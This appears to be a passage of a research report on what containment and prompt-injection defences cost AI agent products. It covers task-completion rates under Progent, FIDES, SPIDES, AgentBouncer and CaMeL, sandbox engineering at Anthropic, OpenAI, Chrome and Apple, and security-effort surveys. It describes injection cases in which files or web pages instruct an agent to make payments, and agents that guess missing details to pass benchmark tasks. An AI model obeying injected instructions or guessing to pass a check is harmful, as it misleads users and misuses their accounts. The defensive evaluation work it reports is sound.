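Progent, a system from the University of California, Berkeley and Santa Barbara (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), restricts an agent's tools but leaves its plan open. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a list of tasks in an email. A model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the Slack tool. A separate program, which uses logic rather than a language model, checks whether each change to the policy would widen the agent's permissions. It automatically applies changes that narrow them, but changes that widen them need approval.

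Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with Progent as without it, and that only 6% of policy changes needed approval. However, in their main tests they approved every such change automatically. Refusing them all would be safer but would block tasks like the one in the example.

A later comparison, *AutoDojo* (2026), tested several defences on the same tasks, mostly with smaller models. Progent and ROPE each reduced task completion by up to 7 points. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. DRIFT, which plans the agent's sequence of tools in advance, reduced completion by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced completion the most on four of the five models, although *AutoDojo* also rates it the most effective defence overall. Avoiding structural limits does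 not guarantee a more useful agent. PIGuard and ProtectAI, which only scan text for injections, cut the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model because they also removed content the agent needed.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reports the test closest to a coding product. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or connects to a server. Fixed rules cover the routine requests, and a model decides the rest according to how safe each one is and how necessary it is for the task. This combines containment with automated approval. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent solved 72.9% with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 0.25% of its harmless tool calls failed.

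AgentBouncer probably hinders the agent so little because it can block one request inside a command and let the rest of the command continue. It also shows the agent what it blocked, much as Cursor does. Another defence stopped a similar share of attacks, but the agent could solve only about 1% of the tasks under it. A defence like that could easily lead a company to conclude that containment ruins a coding agent.

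*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach of FIDES to browser agents. Its defence hides untrusted and private parts of a web page behind placeholders and asks the user before allowing an action that would break its rules. In a test of 56 tasks across 28 imitation websites, the defence lowered the completion rate from about 91% to 86% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 88% to 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 89% to 82% with Claude Sonnet 5. The rate barely changed with Claude Opus 5 and rose from 58% to 67% with Claude Opus 5.5. It rose because the model provider's own safety filters had been blocking some tasks that contained passwords or phishing messages, and hiding this material from the main model avoided some of the refusals.

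These completion rates depend on a cooperative user. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task on average, and the researchers approved every request in the tests without attacks. Some of the burden on users is therefore interruptions rather than failed tasks. Zverev and colleagues also compared defences at the same level of protection by adding approval requests wherever a defence had a gap. In that comparison, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks when the user would answer only a few requests.

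### Extra time and tokens

Most structural defences make extra model calls. A task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 without it. The estimates use the full price for all input text, so discounts for repeated text would lower both ranges. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES's extra calls add time and tokens, and say they had not optimised FIDES for speed.

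AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per coding task. The closest existing defence of its type added about three and a half minutes and three and a half cents. Whether 47 seconds matters depends on the length of the task. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that an undefended agent took 53.5 seconds per task on AgentDyn, a benchmark of short office and shopping jobs. An extra 47 seconds would nearly double the time for such a job, but would matter little for an agent that works overnight.

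Some defences slow an agent more than others. *ActGuard* describes how DRIFT can repeatedly prompt the agent to choose another tool when it departs from its plan, which takes another model call each time. On AgentDojo, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that DRIFT added more time than Progent. DRIFT also reduced task completion more in these comparisons, so a longer wait does not necessarily give users a more capable agent.

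### Which tasks lose most, and whether better models help

Containment interferes most with tasks whose details depend on something the agent will read. *AutoDojo* distinguishes requests by how much they leave open. A request to change an address to one given in the user's message leaves nothing open. For a request to pay the bill in a file, the agent must get the amount and payee from the file, and for a request to do everything on an online to-do list, it must get even the actions from the list. Some defences restrict the agent to read-only tools when a request is open-ended, which blocks attacks but also prevents the agent from doing the job.

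FIDES's results fit this pattern. Banking and Slack have the most tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and each lost about 46 points. Workspace, which has the fewest, lost 16. In many of the banking failures, the policy was working as intended. FIDES treats a file that tells the agent to make a payment the same way whether the user's landlord or a thief wrote it.

SPIDES completed at least 92% of the tasks that depended on what the agent read, which seems to contradict this. But the user could approve blocked actions, and the researchers used what they call the negative version of each of these tasks. This appears to mean that the data gave the agent no reason to act, which would make the task easier to complete safely.

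Stronger models generally lose less when contained. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models lost an average of 13 points with CaMeL, and the other three lost an average of 27. The trend is uneven, since Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than the much older GPT-4.1. FIDES also improved when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. With the security policy switched off, so that only the placeholders could hinder the agent, FIDES with o1 had a task completion rate only 6.3 points below that of an ordinary agent with o1.

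Some of that improvement may come from better guessing. Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that could not read untrusted data at all, and it still passed some tasks that required reading it. It guessed the missing details, or did nothing when that happened to count as correct. It passed many more of these tasks with o1. A lucky guess counts as a completed task in a benchmark, but a user would not want an agent to guess the amount of a bill.

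On some tasks, much of the loss comes from models mishandling placeholders and quarantined answers, which a better model can learn to use properly. Under the same policy, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. The improvement was possible because few of those tasks conflicted with the policy and GPT-4o had mainly been mishandling the placeholders. In the banking tasks, however, even a more capable model can't pay a bill on the instructions in a file if the policy forbids acting on untrusted files. The user has to approve the payment, or the company has to find a reliable way to decide which files to trust.

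## How much engineering time containment takes

Containment takes engineering time once to build the boundary, and more for each later feature that crosses it. No company is known to have published either amount in engineer-weeks for an agent product, though Anthropic and OpenAI have given some dates and described parts of the work. Two older projects, Google's redesign of the Chrome browser and Apple's sandbox rule for Mac apps, are better documented.

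### Cowork's ten days

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, with Claude Code doing most of the work. Felix Rieseberg gave the same figure but added, according to The Decoder, that the team already had some prototypes, that Claude Code provided an extensive foundation, and that the release was a research preview with rough edges. The Decoder also wrote that he was probably talking mainly about the front end, the part of the app that users see.

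If that's right, the ten days may include little of the work on the virtual machine. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for it but gives no build time for any of them. The team's size is also unknown, and a week and a half of work would be 7.5 engineer-weeks for five people but 22.5 for fifteen. The ten-day figure is therefore mainly evidence that a team with the right parts can launch a strictly contained product quickly.

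It also leaves out all work after the launch. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and added a proxy to stop files leaking through its own service. Both jobs belong in the total engineering time for the first version's containment, but Anthropic doesn't say how long they took.

The Windows version came out about four weeks after the Mac version. Even if the virtual machine was the only reason, which Anthropic has not said, it made Windows users wait only about a month longer than Mac users.

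### The Codex sandbox on Windows

OpenAI's account of Codex on Windows gives more detail. Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, when Codex had no Windows sandbox, and published his account on May 13, 2026 (*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). By then OpenAI had built one design and replaced it with another, so the two together probably took no more than eight months. Wiesen doesn't say how many people worked on them, or for how much of that time.

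On Macs and Linux, OpenAI could use isolation tools that came with the system or were already available for it. On Windows, a single requirement, that the agent's commands should have no internet access by default, created a chain of extra work:

1. Windows Firewall can block a user or a program, but it had no way to single out the commands that Codex had started. OpenAI therefore created two new Windows accounts to run those commands, one with internet access and one without.
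2. A new Windows account can't read another user's personal folders. The setup process had to give the new accounts permission to read commonly used folders. This can be slow, so it runs in the background.
3. The main Codex program couldn't reliably start a restricted command under a different account. Engineers wrote a second program whose only job is to start commands from inside the new account.
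4. Engineers put the setup work, which needs an administrator's permission, in a third program so that Codex itself could keep running without special privileges.

Wiesen recalls dozens of decisions that traded security against ease of use, and some early ideas that failed. An engineer estimating the job from its one-line description, "block the network", would have missed most of this work.

The design also affects later features. On a Mac, OpenAI can change what the sandbox allows by generating a new configuration file. On Windows, the file limits are stored as permissions on the user's own folders, and updating them across a large project can be slow. The separate setup program helps by keeping Windows-specific code out of the versions for other systems. But according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex still offers the earlier design as a fallback, so engineers presumably have to maintain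 and test two sandboxes on Windows.

Cursor took three months to extend its sandbox to Linux and Windows, but this is also calendar time, with no count of engineers. These dates suggest that adding a local sandbox on another operating system takes weeks or months, depending heavily on what the operating system already provides.

### Why Chrome's Site Isolation took five years

A browser faces a similar problem to a coding agent because it constantly runs code written by strangers. At launch, Chrome ran web pages in sandboxed processes (separate running programs with few privileges), which made it harder for a malicious page to install software on the computer. But pages from different websites could share a process, so an attacker who took over that process could read data from another site, such as the user's bank. Google later added Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process.

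*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a five-year project in which around 350 contributors made about 4,000 commits, changing or adding roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. The 20 most active contributors made 72% of the commits. If they had spent half their time on the project, they alone would account for 50 engineer-years. The paper gives no figure for engineer-years, but the project was clearly much larger than Cowork or the Codex sandbox.

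Most of the difficulty came from iframes, which are web pages embedded in other pages, such as an advertisement or a video. Chrome's rendering engine, the code that turns a web page into a picture, had always kept a page and its iframes in one process, and many features depended on this. To find a word on a page, for example, Chrome could search each frame in turn. With Site Isolation, the main browser process has to send the search to several processes and combine the results. It also has to handle crashes in any of them and avoid revealing to one site whether the word appeared in another site's frame.

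Reis and colleagues name 31 affected features in an appendix, including printing, spellcheck, zoom, password management and drag and drop, and they say the list is incomplete. Most have little to do with security, but the engineers who built them had relied on an assumption that a new boundary made false.

### Where the boundary runs

Technical obstacles helped delay Site Isolation, according to Charlie Reis in Chromium's interview *What's Up With Site Isolation* (2023). He studied the idea as an intern before Chrome launched, and thought it would be great but too complicated because of iframes. Chrome also shared its rendering engine, WebKit, with Apple's Safari, so the team had to wait until Google split off its own version before it could make such large changes.

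Chrome's first sandbox had been much easier to add because engineers could run several copies of the existing engine, each in its own sandbox, without fundamentally changing how it drew a page. The later boundary split the engine itself, which seems to explain more of the engineering time than the project's start date does. Starting earlier might have saved the team from rewriting some features, but the team would still have had to take apart an engine that was already about a decade old.

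Similarly, Mozilla began its own version of site isolation for Firefox in April 2018 and was still rolling it out three years later, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2021).

Chrome's five years would be a poor forecast for a company adding a sandbox around shell commands. Most agent sandboxes resemble Chrome's first boundary, because they wrap the agent's commands and need little change to the agent itself. Agent products are also younger and smaller than Chrome was, and their engineers have coding agents to help them.

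The comparison with Chrome is closer for defences such as FIDES, which separate trusted from untrusted data inside the agent. An ordinary agent puts the user's request, private files and web pages into one conversation, much as Chrome's engine put several sites into one process. Memory, summaries and delegation to other agents may depend on this material being together. A company that separates it later could have to revisit each feature, as Chrome's engineers did with printing and search.

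### Releasing isolation in stages

Google released Site Isolation in stages. In 2017, it first separated web pages from browser extensions, which affected only about 1% of page loads. It then added a setting that let companies isolate a few valuable websites they chose. Companies using it reported at least 24 problems early on. At each stage, Google recruited volunteers to try the feature, then turned it on for a percentage of users while it watched for crashes and slowdowns.

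Then researchers discovered Spectre, a weakness in computer processors that could let a web page read other data in the same process, and Site Isolation became urgent. Reis says the team spent about the next six months getting the remaining features to work. In the meantime, companies could turn on full isolation if they were willing to put up with broken features such as printing. Google turned on Site Isolation for nearly all desktop users in mid-2018. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* dates the Android version to Chrome 77. That version covers only sites that users log into, because phones have less memory to spare.

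The project was still large, but working in stages protected some users years before a complete version could reach everyone on every device. It also let the team finish in months rather than years when an emergency came. After the full desktop launch, users reported about 20 bugs in the implementation, none serious enough for Google to turn the feature off.

Site Isolation also uses more memory. Reis and colleagues measured an increase of 9–13%, although the typical number of page-rendering processes rose by over 40%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. Going back to an earlier page slowed more, with the 25th-percentile delay rising from 177 to 227 milliseconds. The team accepted this overhead partly because Site Isolation let Chrome undo other defences. Chrome could restore a memory-sharing feature it had disabled, which some web applications needed, including the design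 program AutoCAD, and remove protections that could slow certain code by up to 15%.

The extra work on each new feature is harder to measure. Reis tells Chrome's engineers to keep other sites' data out of the process that displays a page. For instance, an engineer building autofill might find it convenient to keep the user's saved details there, but has to supply only what is needed at the time. Engineers can follow this rule without building a new boundary, but they sometimes get it wrong. Nasko Oskov, another of the project's leaders, told PortSwigger in *Confining untrustworthy code* that the team had recently fixed ways to bypass the isolation in several features, including payment handling and WebSockets, which keep a connection open between a page and a server. Google has not published how many hours this rule or these fixes take.

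### Apple's sandbox rule for Mac apps

Chrome's engineers could redesign both the boundary and the features it affected, but developers who sold programs through Apple's Mac App Store could change only their own programs. Apple required every app in the store to run in a sandbox and declare its entitlements, which are permissions to use particular resources. MacRumors' *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011) reported that Apple had moved the deadline from November 2011 to March 2012. Apple later moved it to June 1, 2012.

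Many of these apps were already on sale, and some depended on access that the sandbox did not allow:

- Atlassian (2012) stopped submitting updates for Sourcetree, a program for managing code, because complying would have meant removing features. It offered new versions on its own website.
- Many Tricks had three apps that worked by simulating a user's actions. Computerwoche reported that Apple offered no entitlement for this, so the company could release only bug fixes in the store and planned to sell major new versions directly.
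- The makers of Alfred also directed users to their website for its biggest new features, according to Computerwoche.
- Panic could not add features to the store version of Coda 2, a program for building websites, without sandboxing it. MacStories' *Mac App Store* describes how the company ran a public test to find out what the sandbox would break.

iMore's *Cause and effect* names two more programs that the rule shut out, Audio Hijack Pro and TextExpander 4. The first recorded sound from other apps, which a sandboxed program could not do.

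Apple's *FAQs on App Sandboxing* allowed existing apps without a sandbox to stay in the store and receive bug fixes, but only sandboxed apps could receive new features. An app that could not comply therefore could not ship new features in the store, whatever the size of its engineering team. This is the clearest publicly documented case of strict containment stopping features outright.

The cause was partly that Apple controlled the exceptions. A developer who needed a missing entitlement could only contact Apple or file a bug report, and then wait. *Fix The Sandbox* (2012) proposed that if the sandbox blocked an approved app from doing something reasonable, Apple should treat this as a bug in the sandbox and add an entitlement. The article supported sandboxing but warned that excluding too many apps would defeat the purpose, since few people could then use only sandboxed apps.

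Apple made some concessions. Besides moving the deadline and allowing bug fixes, it made entitlements easier for developers to specify (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019, *State of the Sandbox*). It is unclear how many of the developers who left the store came back.

Adding containment to an existing app could mean removing features that customers had already paid for, a loss that engineering hours don't measure. Someone designing a new app in 2013 could instead choose features that fitted the sandbox. Public complaints probably make such removals look more common than they were, because developers who complied without much trouble had little reason to write about it. The records also don't include hours for the apps that did comply.

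An agent company has an advantage over those Mac developers because it sets its own limits and can make an exception when a feature needs one. Many Tricks' apps and Cowork's computer-use feature both imitate a person using the computer. Apple gave Many Tricks no entitlement for this, whereas Anthropic ran its feature outside the virtual machine. That was faster, but the feature lost the virtual machine's protection. Developers who write tools for another company's agent are more like the Mac developers. If the company's sandbox blocks their tool, they have to wait for a change or distribute the tool another way.

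### Multipliers for security work

Researchers who estimate the cost of software have tried to put a general number on security. Much of their work uses COCOMO II, a model that Barry Boehm and colleagues developed to predict the effort a project will take:

Effort = A × Size^E × EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EMₙ

Size is the amount of software, usually measured in lines of code. A is a constant fitted to past projects, and E determines how quickly effort grows with size. Each EM is an effort multiplier for one feature of the project, such as how reliable the software must be. A multiplier of 1.27 adds 27% to the estimated effort. Boehm and Venson (2020), in *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, proposed adding a multiplier for the level of security practice.

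Elaine Venson's *The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (2019) collected earlier estimates of how much effort security practices add. The estimates varied widely and mostly came from expert judgement. The table applies some of them to a feature that would otherwise take 152 hours, which is one month of work in COCOMO II according to *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (2016).

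| Model and security rating | Multiplier | Hours for the feature | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II extension, nominal | 1.02 | 155 | Experts, not validated |
| COCOMO II extension, high | 1.27 | 193 | Experts, not validated |
| COCOMO II extension, extra high | 1.75 | 266 | Experts, not validated |
| Weapon systems, high | 1.87 | 284 | Experts and 73 data points, cross-validated |
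| Secure operating systems, high | 1.25–1.5 | 190–228 | Experts, with a case study |
| Secure operating systems, super high | 3.0–3.75 | 456–570 | Experts, with a case study |

Suppose the feature connects an agent to a customer's calendar, and the company aims for the high rating in the COCOMO II extension. Security work then adds 41 hours, or about one working week. In the earlier features-per-quarter model, the contained team stopped keeping up with the uncontained team when containment added one working day per feature, roughly a fifth of that time. If containment added a week to every feature, it would be hard to argue that it slows development only slightly.

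But the multiplier covers much more than containment. It also covers reviewing designs, testing for weaknesses, training staff and tracking known faults. A careful company would do some of this for a calendar connection even without a sandbox. The weapon-systems figure has the most data behind it, but an agent company ships new versions far more often than a weapons contractor and can usually fix a fault with an update.

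Venson also surveyed 110 members of a software-security group on LinkedIn, who reported that security took a median of 20% of the effort on new projects. At 20% of the total, security adds 25% to the rest of the work, which is close to the 1.27 multiplier. The survey gives only limited support for that multiplier, because people in a security group may work on projects that need more security than most, and only about 14% of those invited completed the survey. Respondents also reported how much effort their projects put into security, which doesn't show how much the projects needed.

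*Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a more recent interview study in Germany, suggests where some of the time goes. The most common complaint about secure development was its high cost, closely followed by the extra workload. This work included coordination, documentation and testing, and a better sandbox tool would save little of the time spent on it.

To get firmer figures, Boehm and Venson asked a panel of seventeen people with experience in secure development how much more effort a project would take at the highest level of security practice than at the lowest. The panelists gave estimates in September 2020 and saw a summary of the group's answers. Fourteen of them took part in a second round.

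| Type of work | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1.5 times | 1.96 times |
| Coding and tools | 1.4 times | 2.05 times |
| Checking and testing | 1.75 times | 2.56 times |
| All three multiplied together | 3.7 times | 10.3 times |

A feature that takes 152 hours at the lowest level would take about 560 hours at the highest by the experts' median estimate and about 1,560 by their mean estimate. The mean is so much higher because a few experts gave very high answers. The estimates are therefore poor guides to any particular project, and in 2020 the researchers were still asking companies for project data to test them against.

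The panel's figures also exclude the code for security features, which Boehm and Venson count separately as an increase in software size. The experts' median for that increase rose from 10% at the second-lowest level to 67.5% at the highest. Under this method, a proxy such as the one Anthropic put in front of GitHub would add to the size, while reviewing and attacking it would count toward the multiplier.

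*Reducing Total Ownership Cost (TOC) and Schedule* (Boehm, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2021) also predicts that security work at the start of a project will lower its total cost, because engineers will fix faults soon after introducing them. The paper acknowledges that this claim rests on an analogy with studies of ordinary software defects. Venson quotes one finding from those studies, that a severe fault often costs 100 times more to fix after delivery than during design. That finding may not apply to a missing sandbox. Cursor and OpenAI both added sandboxes to products already in use, and neither describes having to rebuild its product to do so.

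A multiplier can mislead a company planning its containment, because it implies that all containment work grows in proportion to feature work. Some of that work, such as building a boundary, is done only once. If a team spends 110 engineer-weeks a quarter on features and 12 building a boundary, the multiplier is 1.11 in the first quarter but 1.03 averaged over a year. A weekly review of every new connection, by contrast, takes as much time in the fourth quarter as in the first.

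The published multipliers also date from before coding agents became common, so they could now be too low. Suppose an agent halves the ordinary work on the calendar connection to 76 hours, while the 41 hours of security work remain manual. The feature then takes 117 hours instead of 193, but security adds 54% to the ordinary work instead of 27%.

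## Whether teams with stronger security practices ship more slowly

Security work can take a fifth of a project's effort without slowing releases if it saves the team at least as much time repairing faulty ones. This is hard to check one feature at a time, so researchers have compared release speed across organisations with stronger and weaker security practices. The best-known comparisons come from DORA, the programme behind the delivery measures described earlier and now part of Google Cloud. Its surveys suggest that organisations can have both strong security and fast delivery. They are much weaker evidence that one causes the other, and few of the practices they cover limit what a program can access.

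### How DORA scores a team

DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, which focused on security, drew on a survey of more than 1,350 people in over 70 countries. DORA recruited them through email lists, social media, an online panel and word of mouth, so they are not a random sample of the industry. About a quarter worked in development or engineering teams, and most of the others ran systems or managed people.

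Each respondent answered questions about deployment frequency, lead time, failed changes and recovery time for one main application or service. DORA then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar answers. In 2022, the high performers (11% of respondents) deployed several times a day, and at most 15% of their changes caused problems. The low performers (19%) deployed between once a month and once every six months, and about half of their changes caused problems. These labels depend on who answers. DORA rated a quarter of respondents "elite" in 2021, but no group did well enough for that label in 2022.

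DORA often writes that a practice "predicts" better delivery, meaning that teams with more of the practice tend to have higher delivery scores after the statistical model adjusts for the other factors it includes. Each person answers the survey only once, so the results don't show whether the practice came before the better delivery. The method finds correlations, and the researchers infer the direction of cause and effect from their theory.

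### Security and continuous integration

In 2020, attackers got into thousands of organisations by hiding malicious code in SolarWinds software updates. DORA responded by studying the software supply chain, everything that goes into a finished program, including outside libraries and the tools that assemble it. Its 2022 survey asked about 13 practices from SLSA, a framework for preventing tampering with the supply chain.

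The link between these practices and delivery depended on continuous integration, in which a central system automatically builds and tests each change that developers submit. In simplified form, DORA was testing an equation like this:

Delivery = a + b·S + c·C + d·(S × C)

The expected effect of stronger security practices on a team's delivery depends on the strength of its continuous integration. DORA found that security practices had no effect on delivery where continuous integration was missing and a strong positive effect where it was in place.

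This result is plausible because continuous integration can automatically scan every change for known weaknesses. Without continuous integration, somebody has to remember to run the scanner, and each team may do so differently.

The strength of the effect is less clear. Elsewhere in the report, DORA describes the effects of security on delivery as "mixed (though minor)" and warns that the two might conflict where continuous integration is weak. Its chart of the interaction shows the share of respondents whose organisations performed above average on goals such as profitability, rather than delivery performance.

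| | Weaker security practices | Stronger security practices |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker continuous integration | 33% | 46% |
| Stronger continuous integration | 45% | 66% |

Stronger security is associated with a gain of 13 percentage points in the chart's first row and 21 in the second. But a profitable company can ship slowly, so the chart provides little evidence about shipping speed.

Another problem is that the security score includes practices that would help a team release quickly even if they did nothing for security. One of the 13 practices is building releases on a central automated system, which 63% of respondents called very or completely established. Others are defining builds entirely in scripts (58%) and keeping those definitions under version control (56%). Requiring two people to approve every change, which seems more likely to slow a team down, was established for only 45%.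 Part of the correlation may therefore show only that teams with good release systems release more often.

A few of the practices resemble containment, such as isolating builds from each other and preventing a build from fetching anything new while it runs. DORA's model combined all the practices into one score, so the result does not show whether these restrictions slowed teams down.

### Culture and the status of the finding

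An organisation's culture was the best predictor of whether it had adopted the practices. Organisations with high trust and little blame were 1.6 times as likely to have above-average adoption as those focused on power or rules. Engineers are probably more willing to report a weakness if they don't expect punishment for it. However, respondents from the high-trust organisations were no more likely to agree with a second set of security questions, based on a framework from the US standards agency NIST. DORA suspects that people tended to agree with those questions whatever their organisation did.

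The 2022 results are best read as a record of what the survey found that year. DORA calls any new finding "intriguing, but suspect" until someone repeats it. In 2021 it reported that the best-performing teams it surveyed were also good at security, which is consistent with the 2022 results but comes from the same kind of survey. DORA does not share its raw data, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

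That year's survey also produced several strange results. Good documentation, reliability engineering and frequently merging code into one main version all seemed to make delivery worse, though earlier surveys had found the opposite for documentation and frequent merging. The share of respondents with five years or less in the field had also risen from 14% to 35%. DORA tests over a hundred possible links for each report. Even if none were real, a hundred tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five findings by chance. The security result may well be sound, but it would be unwise to plan a product around it.

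### What later surveys found about AI

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% higher instability, meaning more releases that need repair. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

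DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used more AI, although some developers might accept instability because AI lets them fix faults quickly. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout. If AI adds changes faster than a team can check them, a security practice that catches bad changes early could be more useful than it was in 2022. DORA's 2025 list of seven capabilities that increase the benefits of AI includes small changes and good version control, but has no separate entry for security.

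DORA's finding closest to containment concerns internal platforms, the shared tools and services that a company's developers use to build and run software. In organisations with good platforms, more AI use went with better organisational performance but also with more friction in daily work. DORA suggests that the platforms may be stopping AI tools from doing things they shouldn't, for example through tighter security on internal services. If that is right, limits can annoy the people who work within them while helping the organisation. But DORA did not measure the limits directly, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised.

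Good platforms were also associated with slightly more instability. DORA interprets this as risk compensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Similarly, a team that trusts its sandbox might release bolder features sooner and have more small failures. The sandbox would then speed up shipping but reduce incidents by less than its designers expected.

DORA's report on the financial return on AI warns that productivity often dips when a company first adopts AI, according to *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. Developers need time to learn the tools and to review much more code, and later stages such as testing and change approval become bottlenecks.

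### Rust in Android

Google has published figures on a security measure that seems to have made development faster. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers can use such a fault to take over the program. For security, Google adopted Rust, a language for the same kind of work whose compiler rejects most of these mistakes.

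Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compared changes written in the two languages:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later rolled back | About a quarter as many |

A rollback withdraws a change after it has been merged. These figures come from Google's development records, so they don't rely on developers' own accounts, as a survey would. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and counted only those by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. The lower number of revisions has also held since 2023, so a brief burst of enthusiasm probably doesn't explain it.

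The comparison still isn't an experiment, because developers or their managers chose which language to use. They may have chosen Rust for cleaner, more self-contained parts of the system. A C++ change is more likely to touch old code with many hidden dependencies, which would be harder to review in any language. Vander Stoep focused on new and actively developed code, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

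The figures also leave out the time it takes to learn Rust and write the first draft. Reviews of Rust code became much faster between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep suspects was due to growing expertise. A team that judged Rust by its first year might have seen a smaller benefit.

The time saved by having fewer rollbacks depends on how common they are, and Google's chart gives no absolute rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of C++ changes and 1% of Rust changes need a rollback, and that each rollback takes five engineer-days to resolve. Rust then saves 0.15 days per change, or a little over an hour. If the rates were 20% and 5%, it would save three-quarters of a day. Vander Stoep considers the improved stability more important than the quicker reviews, since a rollback can delay other teams and lead to new safeguards that take time to follow.

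Rust is a useful comparison for containment because it shows that restricting engineers can reduce rework enough to make up for the time the restriction takes. But memory safety prevents a type of fault, whereas containment limits the damage after something has gone wrong. A Rust developer usually learns about a forbidden operation from the compiler, before anyone else sees the code, while a sandbox may block something only when a customer with an unusual computer runs the product. A network rule can also rule out a feature altogether, which Rust rarely does.

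Vander Stoep puts sandboxing among the older protections that came "at a high cost to performance and developer productivity", along with emergency patches and tools that scan code for faults. The article gives no separate figure for sandboxing, and Google has kept its older protections. One of them guarded against a memory fault that developers found in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust image library, before its public release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had placed forbidden zones around the affected block, so the fault would have caused a crash but an attacker could not have exploited it. Google gained speed by preventing faults, but it still needed a protection outside the code for one it had not prevented.

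### Waiting for security and working around it

In the 2022 survey, 56% of respondents agreed that their company's security processes slowed the development of the applications they worked on. This statement received the least agreement, which DORA found encouraging. However, the other statements mostly described good practices, and the survey's wording may have encouraged people to agree. DORA also concluded that security tools had a lot of room to improve. The answers don't show how long the delays lasted.

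DORA's interviews suggest some of the causes. Developers described waiting for continuous integration, sometimes for hours, to learn whether a change had fixed a security problem. They wanted to run the same checks on their own computers. Others dealt with a security team only at the start or end of a project and found the team hard to engage. One engineer, whose code the company's application security team had never reviewed, said, "I avoid them usually."

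When teams avoid security reviews, it is harder to measure how much security slows development. A team that skips a slow review ships quickly, and its organisation can still report that it has a review process. DORA describes the same pattern with internal platforms, where developers often build unofficial workarounds if a central team dictates rigid standards without listening to them. The central team also becomes a bottleneck when every request has to go through a ticket queue. DORA recommends giving developers automated self-service tools, much as Google's employees can get new software approved through Upvote.

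Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the past year. Only 37% enforced manual security reviews, and the average organisation enforced fewer than three of eight security checks before deployment.

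In the same survey, 39% said that pressure to release quickly got in the way of fixing security problems before deployment, and 35% cited concern about slowing development. These answers show that companies give up security to protect their schedules, but not how much time the fixes would have taken. A company may overestimate a delay it has never tried to measure. Palo Alto Networks also sells products for closing the gaps it found.

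### Why fast teams may also be secure

Experienced engineers, clean code and good automated tests help a team ship quickly and also make security practices easier to adopt. Teams with stronger security practices could therefore ship faster on average, even if those practices slowed every team down.

Suppose strong security practices lower any team's output by about 7%, and that most of 100 well-run teams have adopted them while most of 100 struggling teams haven't.

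| Type of team | Strong security | Number of teams | Features per quarter, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run | Yes | 80 | 28 |
| Well-run | No | 20 | 30 |
| Struggling | Yes | 20 | 14 |
| Struggling | No | 80 | 15 |

On average, the teams with strong security ship 25.2 features, 40% more than the 18 shipped by the others. Security does not increase output for any team in the table, but a survey that compared only these averages could suggest that it does.

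DORA's model reduces this error by including factors such as culture and continuous integration. The model can't adjust for advantages the survey doesn't measure, and some of DORA's results suggest these advantages matter. To the researchers' surprise, security practices seemed to account for much of the link between continuous integration and delivery performance. DORA said this made it want to examine whether its security score reflected other features of a team, such as general performance.

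The differences between teams are large enough to hide a modest effect of security. In the build records that CircleCI analysed, the most active 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 runs a day within a year, while the bottom quarter saw no measurable increase. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) also reports that a small minority of teams increased the number of changes and kept delivery stable. Speed and stability can therefore rise together, but copying one practice from these unusual teams may not produce the same result.

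The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a tight deadline makes a team both ship quickly and skip its security checks, security will appear to slow development more than it does. The Palo Alto survey suggests that this is common. It is hard to tell which bias is larger, so correcting DORA's result could make security look either better or worse for speed.

Self-reporting adds another source of error. ITPro's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* reports on a survey by Harness, which sells software-delivery tools. Three-quarters of respondents were confident that their agents were secure from end to end, but 88% of that group had had an agent-related security incident in the past year, compared with 87% of all respondents, which implies about 84% of the rest. The confident teams may have run more agents or been better at noticing incidents, but their confidence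 was not a sign that they had avoided them.

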